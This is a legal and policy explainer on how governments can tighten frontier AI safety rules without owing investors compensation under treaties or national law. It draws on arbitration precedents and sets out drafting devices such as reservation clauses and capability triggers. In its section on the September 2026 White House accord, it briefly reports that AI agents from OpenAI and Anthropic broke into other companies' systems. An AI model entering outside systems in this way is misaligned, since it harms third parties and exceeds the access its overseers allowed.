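# Writing AI safety rules that can be tightened quickly without owing investors compensation

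## Why AI safety rules may need to tighten, and how tightening can cost the state money

Frontier AI rules are the laws, licence conditions and formal commitments that apply to *frontier developers*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Most current rules require disclosure. Developers must publish how they will handle the gravest risks from their models and report serious incidents. Governments may want to demand much more, at short notice, if a new model proves more dangerous than they had assumed. By then developers and their investors will have spent heavily under the earlier rules, and some may ask the state to compensate them for the change.

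Courts and arbitrators have decided little or nothing about whether states owe investors compensation for tightening AI safety rules, so lawyers reason from tobacco, energy, mining, pesticides and telecoms, where states also changed the rules after companies had invested. The legal tests apply fairly well to AI because treaties and constitutions rarely distinguish between industries, but the economics are less comparable. A mine earns back its cost over decades, whereas a frontier model may have a successor within months, and its owner can use the data centre for other work. An AI company might therefore lose less from a new rule than a mine owner would, though the rule may also arrive sooner after the company invests.

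### Rules written under uncertainty

Technology can change faster than legislatures can regulate it, which scholars of technology law call the "pacing problem". *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay on how governments should approach advanced AI, gives an example from California. In the summer of 2024 the legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so it overstates the fall in cost, but the $100 million cutoff would very probably have missed the model. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass a second bill to correct the cutoff.

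The tests are imperfect too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and notes the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. A regulator who sets a limit today may be relying on a test that misses an ability the model already has. Winter and Bullock point out that even developers may not know at first what their models can do.

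A government can regulate too soon or too heavily, or it can act too late. Winter and Bullock cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress aimed at home taping and which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. They also cite nuclear power, where heavy regulation arguably deprived the public of cheap, clean energy, though that reading is more open to dispute. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, they point out, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably regulate hastily and badly. Their most telling case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They think a company that released a similar model to the public without warning would probably have broken no law.

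One response is to write rules that officials can update. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, assessed eight recent EU digital laws, including the AI Act, against fourteen criteria of adaptability. In all eight, only the European Commission can start a revision, and scheduled reviews typically come three or five years apart. Schrepel proposes keeping basic principles in the main statute and moving technical thresholds into secondary rules. Winter and Bullock likewise want an agency to define which models count as "frontier", and Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to make it possible to replace the metric behind a threshold as well as the threshold's value.

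This flexibility gives businesses less assurance, as SB 1047 illustrates. Earlier versions of the bill had an easily updated definition without the $100 million figure. Winter and Bullock believe the drafters probably added the figure to assure start-ups that the bill would reach only very large businesses. The figure aged badly, and investors can use reassurances like it to support compensation claims.

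### Light rules now, stronger powers later

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation in the short term but build the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. The strategy includes reporting and transparency duties, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better pay and faster hiring for technical staff, and stronger security at the laboratories. It also includes "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs. Winter and Bullock would let governments spend almost without limit on such preparation, because they expect it to cost taxpayers money but slow innovation very little.

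Their argument rests on four assumptions: that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years; that nobody knows what abilities and risks it will bring; that a technology with military uses on this scale will need some government oversight; and that the capacity to provide oversight takes years to build. The last assumption matters most, because there would be little harm in waiting if a competent regulator could be ready in a few months.

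Winter and Bullock compare the strategy with two rivals. Advocates of *permissionless innovation*, such as the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, want governments to enforce existing law and otherwise encourage voluntary standards. They can point to a long record of clumsy technology regulation. Winter and Bullock reply that these advocates assume, without saying so, that AI will stay fairly harmless. Few people would let the market decide who can own nuclear weapons, and an AI system of comparable military power would also need some rules.

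Advocates of precaution want strict rules early, such as a licensing system that lets companies develop only systems already proven safe. The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids any activity that nobody has proved safe. Winter and Bullock object that a ban may do more harm than the risk it addresses, that research would continue in authoritarian states, and that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a war. They accept a milder version, used by the EU, that weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is and whether rules in a few countries would make it less likely. Bullock (2026) concedes that someone confident in the safety benefits of strict regulation can reasonably find radical optionality too weak, though still better than the status quo.

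Libertarian critics fear that an agency with new powers will look for occasions to use them. Bullock cannot promise that this will never happen, and relies on oversight by elected officials to limit it. A related worry is that a government could use such powers against its political opponents. For this reason, Winter and Bullock do not propose wider emergency powers, and they cite the US Department of War's treatment of Anthropic after a contract dispute as a warning.

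Preparing to regulate may be cheap, but using the prepared powers can oblige the state to compensate the companies affected. The essay leaves out this cost. Light regulation may increase the amount owed, because each year of it attracts more money from investors who have known nothing else. But a government that says from the start that its light rules are provisional gives those investors fair warning. Which effect prevails depends a good deal on what the state puts in writing, and to whom.

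### From an invitation to a claim

The legal problem usually develops in four steps. An imaginary case shows them:

1. The state invites investment. A country offers cheap land for data centres, and its minister writes to one foreign developer that the government will add no testing duties for eight years.
2. The company spends. The developer builds a $4 billion data centre and signs electricity contracts that it cannot leave.
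3. The rule changes. Two years later parliament requires every developer to pass a government safety test before training a larger model. The new centre stands half idle for nine months.
4. The company claims. The developer asks the state for the money it lost in those months.

The minister's letter is a *specific commitment*, an assurance the state gives to an identified investor or a narrow group by contract, letter, licence or targeted law. A speech welcoming AI companies in general would not be one. The developer's belief that it would face no new tests may be a *legitimate expectation*, meaning a belief about the state's future conduct that the state's own acts created and that the law protects. A rival that received no letter and assumed the rules would stay light has a much weaker case, even if it lost the same amount.

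The developer may be able to use an *investment treaty*, an agreement in which states promise certain treatment to each other's investors. Its home country and the host country might have signed one in the 1990s, long before frontier AI existed. Many such treaties provide for *investor-state arbitration*, in which a foreign investor sues a state before a tribunal instead of in the state's courts. Typically the developer and the state would each choose one arbitrator, and a third would preside. The developer would probably rely on *fair and equitable treatment*, the treaty standard under which investors bring most legitimate-expectation claims. It would argue that a state treats an investor unfairly if it attracts the investor with a written promise and then breaks it. If the tribunal agrees, the expectation is *compensable*, meaning that the state must pay for acting contrary to it. The developer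 would then recover something for its nine idle months, while the rival, on the same facts but without the letter, would probably recover nothing.

National and European courts also protect legitimate expectations, but more often by setting a decision aside or by requiring officials to consult or allow more time. They usually award money only if further conditions are met.

The remaining terms describe wording that a drafter can use or avoid.

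| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation clause | A contract term that freezes the law for an investor or promises payment if it changes | A data-centre contract obliges the state to refund any cost that a new safety law adds before 2035. |
| Reservation clause | Wording in a statute, licence or contract that keeps the state's power to change the rules | A training licence allows the regulator to tighten its conditions at any time on safety grounds. |
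| Capability trigger | A measured model ability that, once reached, brings a stated obligation into force | A developer must add security controls once its model can break into a test network unaided. |
| Compute threshold | An amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic), that stands in for capability | A reporting duty covers every model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. |
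| Sunset clause | A provision under which a rule, power or permission ends on a set date unless renewed | A permission to sell a model ends after two years unless the regulator renews it. |
| Changeover period | The time to comply between the announcement of a new rule and its application | Developers have 60 days to prepare for a new safety test. |
| Grandfathering | Leaving existing models, plants or licences under the old rules | The new test applies only to models that developers release after 1 June. |

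### Broken expectations, taken property and the lawfulness of the change

Governments often raise safety standards, and companies ordinarily bear the expense, so most tightening costs the state nothing beyond administration. The state may have to pay compensation if a claimant can show more than the expense of complying. The two main ways of doing so are easy to confuse.

A claim about an expectation depends on what the state said or did before the company invested, and the loss can be partial. In the imaginary case, the developer still owns its data centre and will soon run it at full capacity, but it could bring this kind of claim because it had a letter from the state. For a claim about property, the question is how much the company has left. The state may have seized the asset outright, or regulated it so heavily that the owner keeps little more than the title. US lawyers call the second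 situation a *regulatory taking*, meaning that the regulation counts as taking property and requires payment. A ban on all large-scale training might be one if it left a purpose-built centre with no profitable use, even if no official had promised anything. Such complete losses should be rare, because an owner can usually rent out computing power for other purposes.

The two claims overlap because a promise can also strengthen a property claim by shaping the owner's expectations. Since a 1978 case about New York's Grand Central Terminal, US courts have generally weighed three things in property claims: the owner's economic loss, the character of the government's action, and how much the rule upsets the expectations on which the owner invested.

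A state may have to compensate investors for tightening a rule even when the change is lawful and the rule stays in force. The US Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use if it gives just compensation. Most investment treaties likewise allow a state to expropriate for a public purpose if it follows due process, does not discriminate and pays compensation.

A rule change is unlawful if it breaches a duty, for example because an agency exceeded its statutory powers or singled out one company without a reason. A national court can then strike the measure down, whereas an arbitral tribunal will normally leave it in place and order the state to pay. In principle the payment should put the investor where it would have been without the breach, which can be more than the market value owed for a lawful taking. A valid statute can also breach a treaty, because a state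 cannot rely on its own law to excuse a breach of its international obligations. Drafters who check a bill only against their own constitution will miss such a breach.

A state may pay lawyers for years even if it wins against an investor. Officials who expect a claim may also delay or soften a rule, and for a safety rule the delay could matter more than the legal bill.

### Frontier rules in December 2026

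The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A Code of Practice spells out these duties and requires each company to write a safety framework and a report on how a given model complies with it. The United States has no comparable federal statute, but *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists three states with frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 passed in 2025. The AI Law Tracker, an online register, lists New York's RAISE Act with a date of 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026, and its law goes further by requiring an annual independent audit, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). A federal executive order of June 2026 asks for a month's access to advanced models before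 release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

There is also the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of the AI developer xAI. It followed reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, keep them from entering outside systems, hire independent auditors, and have a board committee review progress. Trump described the commitments as "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

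The original text gave no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold the board committee's first compliance meeting. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline.

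In a future claim, it would matter that the companies made these commitments and that nothing in the four points commits the government to go no further. A claimant might still quote Trump, who called the agreement "a form of protection" in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That argument would be awkward for Meta, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters the same day that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do", as Duball records.

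Careful drafting cannot remove the risk of having to pay compensation. Tribunals apply the treaty and are not bound by the host state's statute or by one another's decisions. Ministers will also keep writing letters to investors, and those letters can support claims. The practical question is which drafting features lower the risk, and by how much, without slowing the state's response to a dangerous model.

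## Finding out who could claim, and under which treaty or law

A company's rights against the state depend on its nationality as well as on any promise it received. A Chinese developer with a data centre in Germany may be able to take Germany to arbitration, while a German competitor with an identical data centre has to use the courts. Before choosing any wording, drafters therefore need to list the companies that a tighter rule could hurt and the rights each one has. For a foreign company, they check its nationality, whether it has an investment in the country, what the two states promised each other, and whether the treaty has a security exception.

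Technology companies have brought few treaty claims so far. *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026) lists fourteen cases since 2003, including one that never went beyond a formal warning. Nine are pending, and only one of the other five ended in a final ruling. In that case, Colombia defeated a US company that wanted to keep its contract to run the ".co" internet domain. None of the fourteen concerns an AI safety rule.

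### The claimant's nationality

An investment treaty protects only investors from the states that signed it, so American developers are covered in only some countries. The United States has investment treaties with nine EU members, all in central and eastern Europe, so a US lab with a data centre in Poland could probably take Poland to arbitration. Its American nationality would not let it do the same to Germany, France, Ireland, the United Kingdom or, since 2023, Canada.

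Chinese companies are better placed to bring claims in Europe. According to Schreuer (2026), in *European Legislation and Obligations under Public International Law*, China has an investment treaty in force with every EU member except Ireland. A law firm requested this legal opinion and its conclusions favour investors, but anyone can check this claim against the treaties.

A company may also own its local business through a subsidiary in a third country, and that subsidiary may have its own treaty rights. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, held its Swedish company through a subsidiary, Huawei Technologies Coöperatief U.A., according to the case register of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Huawei nevertheless sued Sweden in its own name under the China–Sweden treaty. The drafter should look up every company in the ownership chain.

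A company that restructures to gain treaty protection may lose its claim if it could already foresee the dispute. In 2010 Australia announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. The next year Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company and claimed under the treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. The tribunal dismissed the claim in 2015 as an abuse of rights, because the dispute was foreseeable when the company restructured. By the same reasoning, announcing a specific AI rule early makes it harder for developers to gain treaty protection by restructuring afterwards. A vague warning that rules may tighten would probably not be enough.

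The national government defends a treaty claim even if a province or a US state made the rule. When the Canadian company Methanex challenged California's ban on a petrol additive, the US federal government defended the case and won. It could likewise have to defend a claim over a frontier AI law passed by California or New York.

EU member states cannot defend themselves against a treaty claim by pointing to EU law. Schreuer was writing about a January 2026 proposal that would let the European Commission exclude "high-risk suppliers" of communications technology. A member state would still be bound by both EU law and its treaties with outside countries, and might have to pay compensation for obeying the EU. Under the AI Act, the Commission itself enforces the duties on general-purpose models, and the EU is not a party to its members' bilateral treaties, so a claimant would have to find an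 act by a member state to challenge.

### An investment in the territory

Treaties usually protect only investments in the host state's territory. Most define an investment broadly enough to cover companies, shares, contracts and intellectual property. Tribunals at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, also tend to ask whether the claimant contributed money or assets, took a risk, stayed for some time and helped the host state's economy. This is the *Salini* test, named after a 2001 case involving Morocco, and a data centre should pass it easily.

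An AI model is less certain to count as an investment. McLaughlin (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law*, argues that an AI system can qualify if local law protects it through copyright, a patent or trade secrecy. Tribunals have accepted trademarks and patents. Data is a harder case, because neither EU nor US law treats it as something a company owns. Horváth and Klinkmüller, whom McLaughlin cites, think that raw data involves no risk and has no meaningful duration. Mitchell and Hepburn expect tribunals to be more generous to businesses that depend on moving data across borders. No published award settles the question, but a developer can often avoid it by claiming for its whole local business, because tribunals tend to treat an operation as a unit.

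Developers that only sell online have the bigger problem of showing that they invested in the country at all. Lightfoot and colleagues collect six rulings on this, and investors lost two of them. In *Bayview v. Mexico*, Texan irrigation districts complained that Mexico had kept river water from them. The tribunal held that NAFTA, the former trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, did not protect investors whose investments lay wholly in their own country. In *Apotex v. United States*, a Canadian drug maker had done the work in Canada that US approval required, and the tribunal treated its exports as cross-border trade.

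The other four rulings went the investor's way:

- In *SGS v. Philippines*, a liaison office with a few employees was enough, although the company did most of its work abroad.
- In *LESI v. Algeria*, the tribunal accepted that a contractor may spend part of the money at home if it spends it on the foreign project.
- In *European Media Ventures v. Czech Republic*, a contract counted as a Czech investment because it concerned a licence to broadcast there.
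- In *Société Générale v. Dominican Republic*, loans that a French bank paid out from France counted because the borrowers and the economic effects were Dominican.

Lightfoot and colleagues infer that a subsidiary, servers, local users, revenue, registered intellectual property or local contracts might each be enough to make a company an investor. They accept that a tribunal may see a purely online company as a trader, which would leave it without a claim. Their inference looks too generous for users and revenue alone. Apotex wanted to sell to American patients and still counted as an exporter, while every investor that won had something more definite in the host state than customers. Two of the three authors are partners or counsel at Cooley, a law firm with many technology clients.

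A licensing law may accidentally give treaty rights to foreign AI developers that had none. Some countries require a foreign AI service to obtain a licence or install local servers, and Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, points out that the developer can then argue that it has invested there. The treaty between the United States and Rwanda, for example, lists "licences, authorisations, permits and similar rights" as investments. Such a law may still be worth having, because a local office gives the regulator premises to inspect and a company to fine, but the drafter should first count the developers that might gain the right to claim.

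Companies that have not yet entered the market can rarely claim. McLaughlin notes that only a minority of treaties protect investors before they invest, so a state can usually block a foreign takeover of an AI company without breaching a treaty. The USMCA, which replaced NAFTA, is an exception because its rules against discrimination also cover investors still trying to enter the market.

### What the states promised

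Lightfoot and colleagues report that almost 95% of investment treaties include fair and equitable treatment. The wording varies, however, and an expectation claim depends heavily on it.

Many older treaties, such as the one between China and Germany, promise fair and equitable treatment without listing what would breach it. Tribunals have had to decide what the phrase means, and several have treated investors' legitimate expectations as central. Eftekhar relies on this reading to argue that a developer that invests in a country without AI laws, and plans its spending accordingly, could have grounds for a claim if a strict law arrives later. McLaughlin thinks that such claims would probably fail unless the state had made a specific commitment, because AI and its regulation are both at an early stage. The two positions are compatible, since Eftekhar is describing who could bring a claim and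 McLaughlin is assessing whether it would succeed. McLaughlin's point has grown stronger since 2023, because a developer that invests today, with the AI Act in force and several US states legislating, would struggle to show that it expected no rules.

Other treaties, such as the free trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, limit the promise to the *minimum standard of treatment* in customary international law, meaning the least that any state owes to foreigners. In *Waste Management v. Mexico* (2004), a tribunal applying this standard looked for conduct that was "arbitrary, grossly unfair, unjust or idiosyncratic". A safety rule that applies to every developer and comes with reasons is unlikely to fit that description, even if it disrupts an investor's plans.

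CETA, the trade agreement between the EU and Canada, goes further and lists the breaches in Article 8.10: denial of justice, fundamental breaches of due process, "manifest arbitrariness", targeted discrimination on grounds such as race or religion, and abusive treatment such as coercion. The EU and Canada can add to the list only by agreement. Frustrating an investor's expectations is not on the list, but the tribunal "may take into account" whether the state made "a specific representation to an investor to induce a covered investment" that the investor relied on and the state then frustrated. Under Article 8.9, "the mere fact that a Party regulates" is no breach, even if the change "interferes with an investor's expectations, including its expectations of profits".

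Under CETA, the minister's letter would help the imaginary data-centre developer's case, but the developer would also have to show, for example, that the state had acted with manifest arbitrariness. Under a treaty with an open promise, the letter alone might be enough. These CETA articles take effect only once every EU member state has ratified the agreement, so for now they are more useful as a model for new treaties than as a defence.

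Three other clauses are relevant. The first is *national treatment*, which requires a state to treat foreign investors no worse than its own in like circumstances. A frontier rule can look discriminatory without anyone intending it, because in most countries every developer above a high compute threshold is foreign. The tribunal in *Siemens v. Argentina* looked mainly at a measure's effect, while the one in *Pope & Talbot v. Canada* accepted measures that had a reasonable relationship to rational policies. McLaughlin prefers to ask about purpose, and a genuine safety rule would pass that test. Drafters can help by recording their safety reasons and by not setting the threshold just above the size of a favoured domestic developer's model.

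Some newer treaties also forbid states from demanding that investors hand over technology. Lightfoot and colleagues think this ban could cover a rule requiring a foreign developer to give the authorities access to its model before it can operate, even if the state calls the rule a cybersecurity measure. McLaughlin adds that forced disclosure without confidentiality could destroy so much of a company's value that it amounts to expropriation. A law on government testing should therefore limit who can see the model and what they may do with it.

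The last is the *most-favoured-nation* clause, under which a state must treat an investor at least as well as investors from any third country. Claimants use it to rely on better terms in the host state's other treaties. Tribunals disagree about whether those terms can include the right to arbitrate. In *Plama v. Bulgaria* (2005), the tribunal refused because the treaty did not clearly allow it. On 26 June 2026, the Swedish Supreme Court held that such a clause can extend to the right to arbitrate, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Same but Different?*. A drafter who finds narrow arbitration rights in one treaty should therefore also check the state's broader treaties.

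### Exceptions for security

Governments will often defend a sudden AI rule as a matter of national security. Whether that defense helps them under a treaty depends on the treaty's text, and McLaughlin finds that the vast majority of treaties contain no exceptions. Among China's treaties with EU members, Schreuer finds a security exception only in Finland's, and it applies only in war, armed conflict or another emergency in international relations. The risk that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen might not qualify as such an emergency.

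Two cases against India show how much can depend on a treaty's wording. Antrix, a state-owned Indian company, had agreed to lease satellite spectrum to a firm called Devas, but annulled the contract on the instructions of the government, which cited national security. Investors in Devas went to one tribunal, and Deutsche Telekom, which also held shares, went to another. The Devas tribunal attributed 60% of the termination to essential security interests and reduced the damages, while the Deutsche Telekom tribunal rejected the security defence, according to *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, a survey by the law firm White & Case.

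India's treaty with Mauritius, which the Devas investors used, excused action "directed to" the protection of essential security interests. Its treaty with Germany excused action only "to the extent necessary" for that purpose, which gave the tribunal under that treaty more to review. Judging by the 60% figure, if a government restricts a foreign AI model partly for safety and partly to help local companies, a tribunal may excuse only the safety part.

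A *self-judging* exception can give a state more room because it covers whatever the state itself considers necessary for its security. Tribunals may read other security exceptions narrowly. Some lawyers confine "essential security interests" to military matters, although the tribunal in *LG&E v. Argentina* accepted that an economic crisis could be as severe as an invasion. Exceptions for other purposes may not protect a state from paying compensation. In the mining case *Eco Oro*, the tribunal held that an environmental exception did not excuse Colombia from doing so.

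As a last resort, states can plead *necessity*, a general defence that does not depend on the treaty's wording. They must show that they faced a grave and imminent peril, that their act was the only way to meet it, and that it did not seriously harm another essential interest. A precautionary AI rule would probably fail the "imminent" test, because it is meant to be adopted before the danger is that close, and the "only way" test, because a regulator can usually think of a milder rule.

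Some tribunals defer to governments on security even without such a defence. In *Global Telecom v. Canada* (2020), the tribunal gave Canada considerable latitude over its decision to stop a foreign investor from converting its shares into voting shares. This deference helps a state that can show a proper security review, but it protects the state less than clear treaty wording would.

### The claims now pending

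Of the pending cases, *Huawei v. Sweden* is the closest to a frontier AI dispute, because Sweden acted on a forecast of danger. In 2020 its telecoms regulator excluded Huawei from the country's 5G networks over fears that the Chinese government could use the equipment for spying. Huawei began arbitration in January 2022. In its *Request for Arbitration*, it alleges unfair treatment, discrimination and expropriation, and seeks the full amount of its losses, reportedly more than $625 million. The discrimination claim may be the hardest to win because, according to Schreuer, the China–Sweden treaty does not include national treatment.

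Sweden asked the tribunal to decide its preliminary objections before the merits, which could have ended the case early. The tribunal refused in 2023 because the objections were closely tied to the merits, according to Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim* (2023). The main hearing ran from 25 November to 5 December 2024 (ICSID, *Procedural Order No. 8*, 2024). Lightfoot and colleagues still listed the case as pending in 2026.

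Three other disputes had reached the formal notice stage by early 2026. A notice warns the state that a claim may follow and usually opens a period for negotiation.

- **Wingtech and the Netherlands.** In September 2025 the Dutch government used the Goods Availability Act to intervene in Nexperia, a chip maker that the Chinese company Wingtech owns. It alleged that production assets, money and intellectual property were improperly leaving Europe. Wingtech gave notice under the China–Netherlands treaty, and the threatened claim is for $8 billion.
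- **Hikvision and Canada.** In June 2025 Canada ordered the Chinese camera maker Hikvision to stop all operations there, citing the risk of espionage. Hikvision challenged the order in Canada's Federal Court and also threatened a treaty claim.
- **Coupang's investors and South Korea.** After a data breach at the online retailer Coupang, its American investors alleged that Korea had treated the company more harshly than comparable Korean and Chinese firms.

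In all three cases, the government acted against a named company. A rule that applies to every developer above a stated capability would be harder to attack as discriminatory, though an emergency order against one dangerous model would be much more like these cases. Not every notice leads to a claim. Uber gave notice to Colombia in 2019 over an order against its ride-hailing service, but a Colombian court revoked the order a few months later and Uber never registered a claim.

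### Changing the treaty

A government that finds a treaty exposing it to claims can try to amend it, agree with the other state on how to interpret it, or end it. An amendment needs the other state's consent and normally ratification by both. EU members also need authorisation under a 2012 EU regulation before they renegotiate a treaty with a non-EU country. McLaughlin recommends using amendments to list the conduct that breaches fair treatment and to make clear that national treatment forbids discrimination based on nationality.

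A joint interpretation is quicker because the two governments do not have to reopen the treaty. They state together what an existing clause means, and tribunals must at least take the statement into account. In 2001 the three NAFTA governments declared that fair and equitable treatment in their agreement required nothing beyond the customary minimum standard. Two governments could do the same for AI, for example by agreeing that a general safety rule does not breach the treaty merely because it is stricter than earlier rules. An investor with a case under way would probably object that the states were changing the clause, not interpreting it.

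Ending the treaty takes longest, because *survival clauses* continue to protect existing investments. Many lawyers call these "sunset clauses", although they extend protection. Under the China–Germany treaty, either state can now leave on twelve months' notice, but existing investments stay protected for another twenty years. If Germany gave notice on 1 January 2027, a Chinese data centre that opened during 2027 would still have treaty rights at the end of 2047. The survival period is ten, fifteen or twenty years in most of China's other treaties with EU members, and five in Italy's.

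Two states can agree to cancel the survival clause along with the treaty. Twenty-three EU members did so in 2020 for about 130 treaties among themselves. But in *Adria Group v. Croatia* (2023), the tribunal refused to let that agreement remove protection from a Dutch investor that had relied on the old treaty. Schreuer takes this as a sign that investors may keep rights that the states cannot withdraw. The 2020 agreement rests on the opposing view, that states that made a treaty can also undo it. Until tribunals settle the point, it is safer for a drafter to assume that the treaties now in force will cover the data centres being built today.

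Some states have also promised foreign investors arbitration in domestic investment statutes. Repealing the statute may not prevent claims, because the tribunal in *Rumeli v. Kazakhstan* held that a state cannot remove rights that a foreign investor has already acquired under such a statute.

### Claimants with shares, and claimants without a treaty

Shareholders can often claim separately from the company. Both the Devas and the Coupang disputes involve shareholders acting for themselves. A foreign fund with a stake in a US lab could claim if its home state has a suitable treaty with the United States. Singapore has one, but Japan and the United Arab Emirates do not. McLaughlin notes that ICSID tribunals have been lenient towards state-owned claimants, so state ownership would not necessarily disqualify the fund.

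Domestic companies normally have no treaty rights against their own government, but they can still win compensation in its courts. Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*, reported that a Copenhagen court had awarded damages to the Danish network operator TDC NET, which had to remove Huawei equipment. The court found that the removal went beyond regulation. TDC NET was Huawei's customer, so a drafter who listed only suppliers as possible claimants would have missed it. An order to withdraw an AI model could likewise hurt the hospitals, banks and software companies that built their products on it.

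The table applies the check to four typical claimants.

| Claimant | Possible legal basis | Main obstacle | What could increase the state's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lab with a European data centre | A US treaty in nine EU countries, such as Poland; elsewhere, a treaty that covers another company in its chain of owners, or national and EU law | Many host countries have no US treaty that allows arbitration | A written promise about future rules, under a treaty with an open fair-treatment clause |
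| Chinese developer selling online in Germany | The China–Germany treaty | Users and revenue alone may not amount to an investment in Germany | A duty to hold a licence, install servers or open a local office |
| Foreign fund with shares in a US lab | A treaty between its home state and the United States, such as Singapore's free trade agreement | No treaty for funds from Japan or the United Arab Emirates; US agreements often promise only the customary minimum standard | A measure that singles out the lab, or its foreign shareholders |
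| Domestic lab without treaty rights | The national constitution and courts, including takings law in the United States; EU law in member states | No access to treaty arbitration, and stricter conditions for money awards in many courts | An order that goes beyond ordinary regulation, as the Copenhagen court found for TDC NET |

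## How tribunals decide whether a change of rules broke a legitimate expectation

A company covered by a treaty must still show that the state treated it unfairly. Arbitrators have developed the test for this through their awards over the past twenty-five years, and they agree more on which questions to ask than on how to answer them. A drafter who knows the questions can often tell which claims would fail and which would depend on the arbitrators hearing the case.

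### The questions in order

Tribunals seldom set out the test as a list, and some deal with two questions at once. Most awards nevertheless cover this ground:

1. What did the state say or do? The claimant has to identify the conduct that created its expectation, such as a contract, a letter, a licence or a statute. In the imaginary data-centre case, the developer would produce the minister's letter.
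2. Did the investor know of it when it invested? Tribunals look at what the investor could expect on the day it committed its money. A letter that arrived after the developer had finished building could not have persuaded it to build.
3. Would a careful investor have relied on it? The claimant should have found out how likely the rules were to change. The developer's case weakens if parliament was already debating a testing bill, or if its own lawyers had warned that a minister cannot bind parliament.
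4. Did this investor in fact rely on it? Board papers and loan agreements usually supply the answer. If the board had approved the data centre before anyone asked for the letter, the developer would struggle.
5. Do the state's reasons outweigh the investor's loss? The tribunal considers why the state changed the rule, how far the change went and what it cost the investor.

Arbitrators disagree about when to consider the state's reasons for changing the rules. Some consider them when deciding what the investor could legitimately expect. On this approach, a sensible developer knows that governments respond to new dangers, so a well-founded safety test does not break a legitimate expectation. Others first find that the investor had an expectation and then ask whether the state had a good enough reason to break it, which leaves the state with more to justify. In *Disentangling Legal Stability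 from Legitimate Expectations*, a study of renewable-energy disputes, Yu (2024) attributes much of the inconsistency between awards to this mixture of methods.

### From Tecmed to Parkerings

Much of the doctrine's early influence came from a passage in the ICSID case *Tecnicas Medioambientales Tecmed S.A. v. The United Mexican States* (*Tecmed*, 2003). Tecmed, a Spanish company, owned a hazardous-waste landfill outside Hermosillo, Mexico. After local protests, its subsidiary agreed to move the landfill on condition that it could keep operating until a new site was ready. In November 1998 the federal environmental agency refused to renew the operating permit, although there was still no new site.

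The tribunal found for Tecmed. It held that a foreign investor expects the state to act "free from ambiguity and totally transparently", and to let the investor "know beforehand any and all rules and regulations that will govern its investments".

No government could meet that standard if tribunals applied it literally. Tecmed would probably have won even under the strictest modern reading, because the facts amounted to a specific assurance. The authorities had publicly declared that the old landfill would close once the new one was ready, and the official who refused the permit conceded in evidence that the company had expected to stay until then. The agency had also known about the company's permit breaches for about two months, but raised them only six days before the permit ran out, too late for the company to fix them. Later tribunals still adopted the broad standard, and according to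 Yu it became common to presume that investors' legitimate expectations included a stable legal framework.

In *Saluka v. Czech Republic* (2006), brought by a Dutch shareholder in a Czech bank, the tribunal held that an investor's own hopes and calculations did not determine which expectations were legitimate. An investor could expect the state to act in good faith, for reasons "reasonably justifiable by public policies", and without manifest inconsistency, secrecy or discrimination. The Czech Republic still lost, because it had helped competing banks with their bad debts but not this one. An AI rule that exempted one domestic laboratory without a safety reason would invite the same criticism.

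The tribunal in *Parkerings v. Lithuania* (2007) looked more closely at the investor's own conduct. Parkerings, a Norwegian company, had agreed to run car parks in Vilnius, and Lithuania then changed its laws several times. The tribunal asked whether the state had given any explicit or implied assurance, what the circumstances were at signing, and whether the company had investigated the risks. It rejected the claim because Lithuania was moving from the Soviet Union towards EU membership, so any investor should have expected its laws to change. Frontier AI law is just as visibly unfinished in 2026, so *Parkerings* is one of the more useful precedents for a state that tightens it.

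### Specific commitment or radical change

Most tribunals now accept that a state may change its laws, but they still disagree about what protects an investor to whom the state has made no specific promise.

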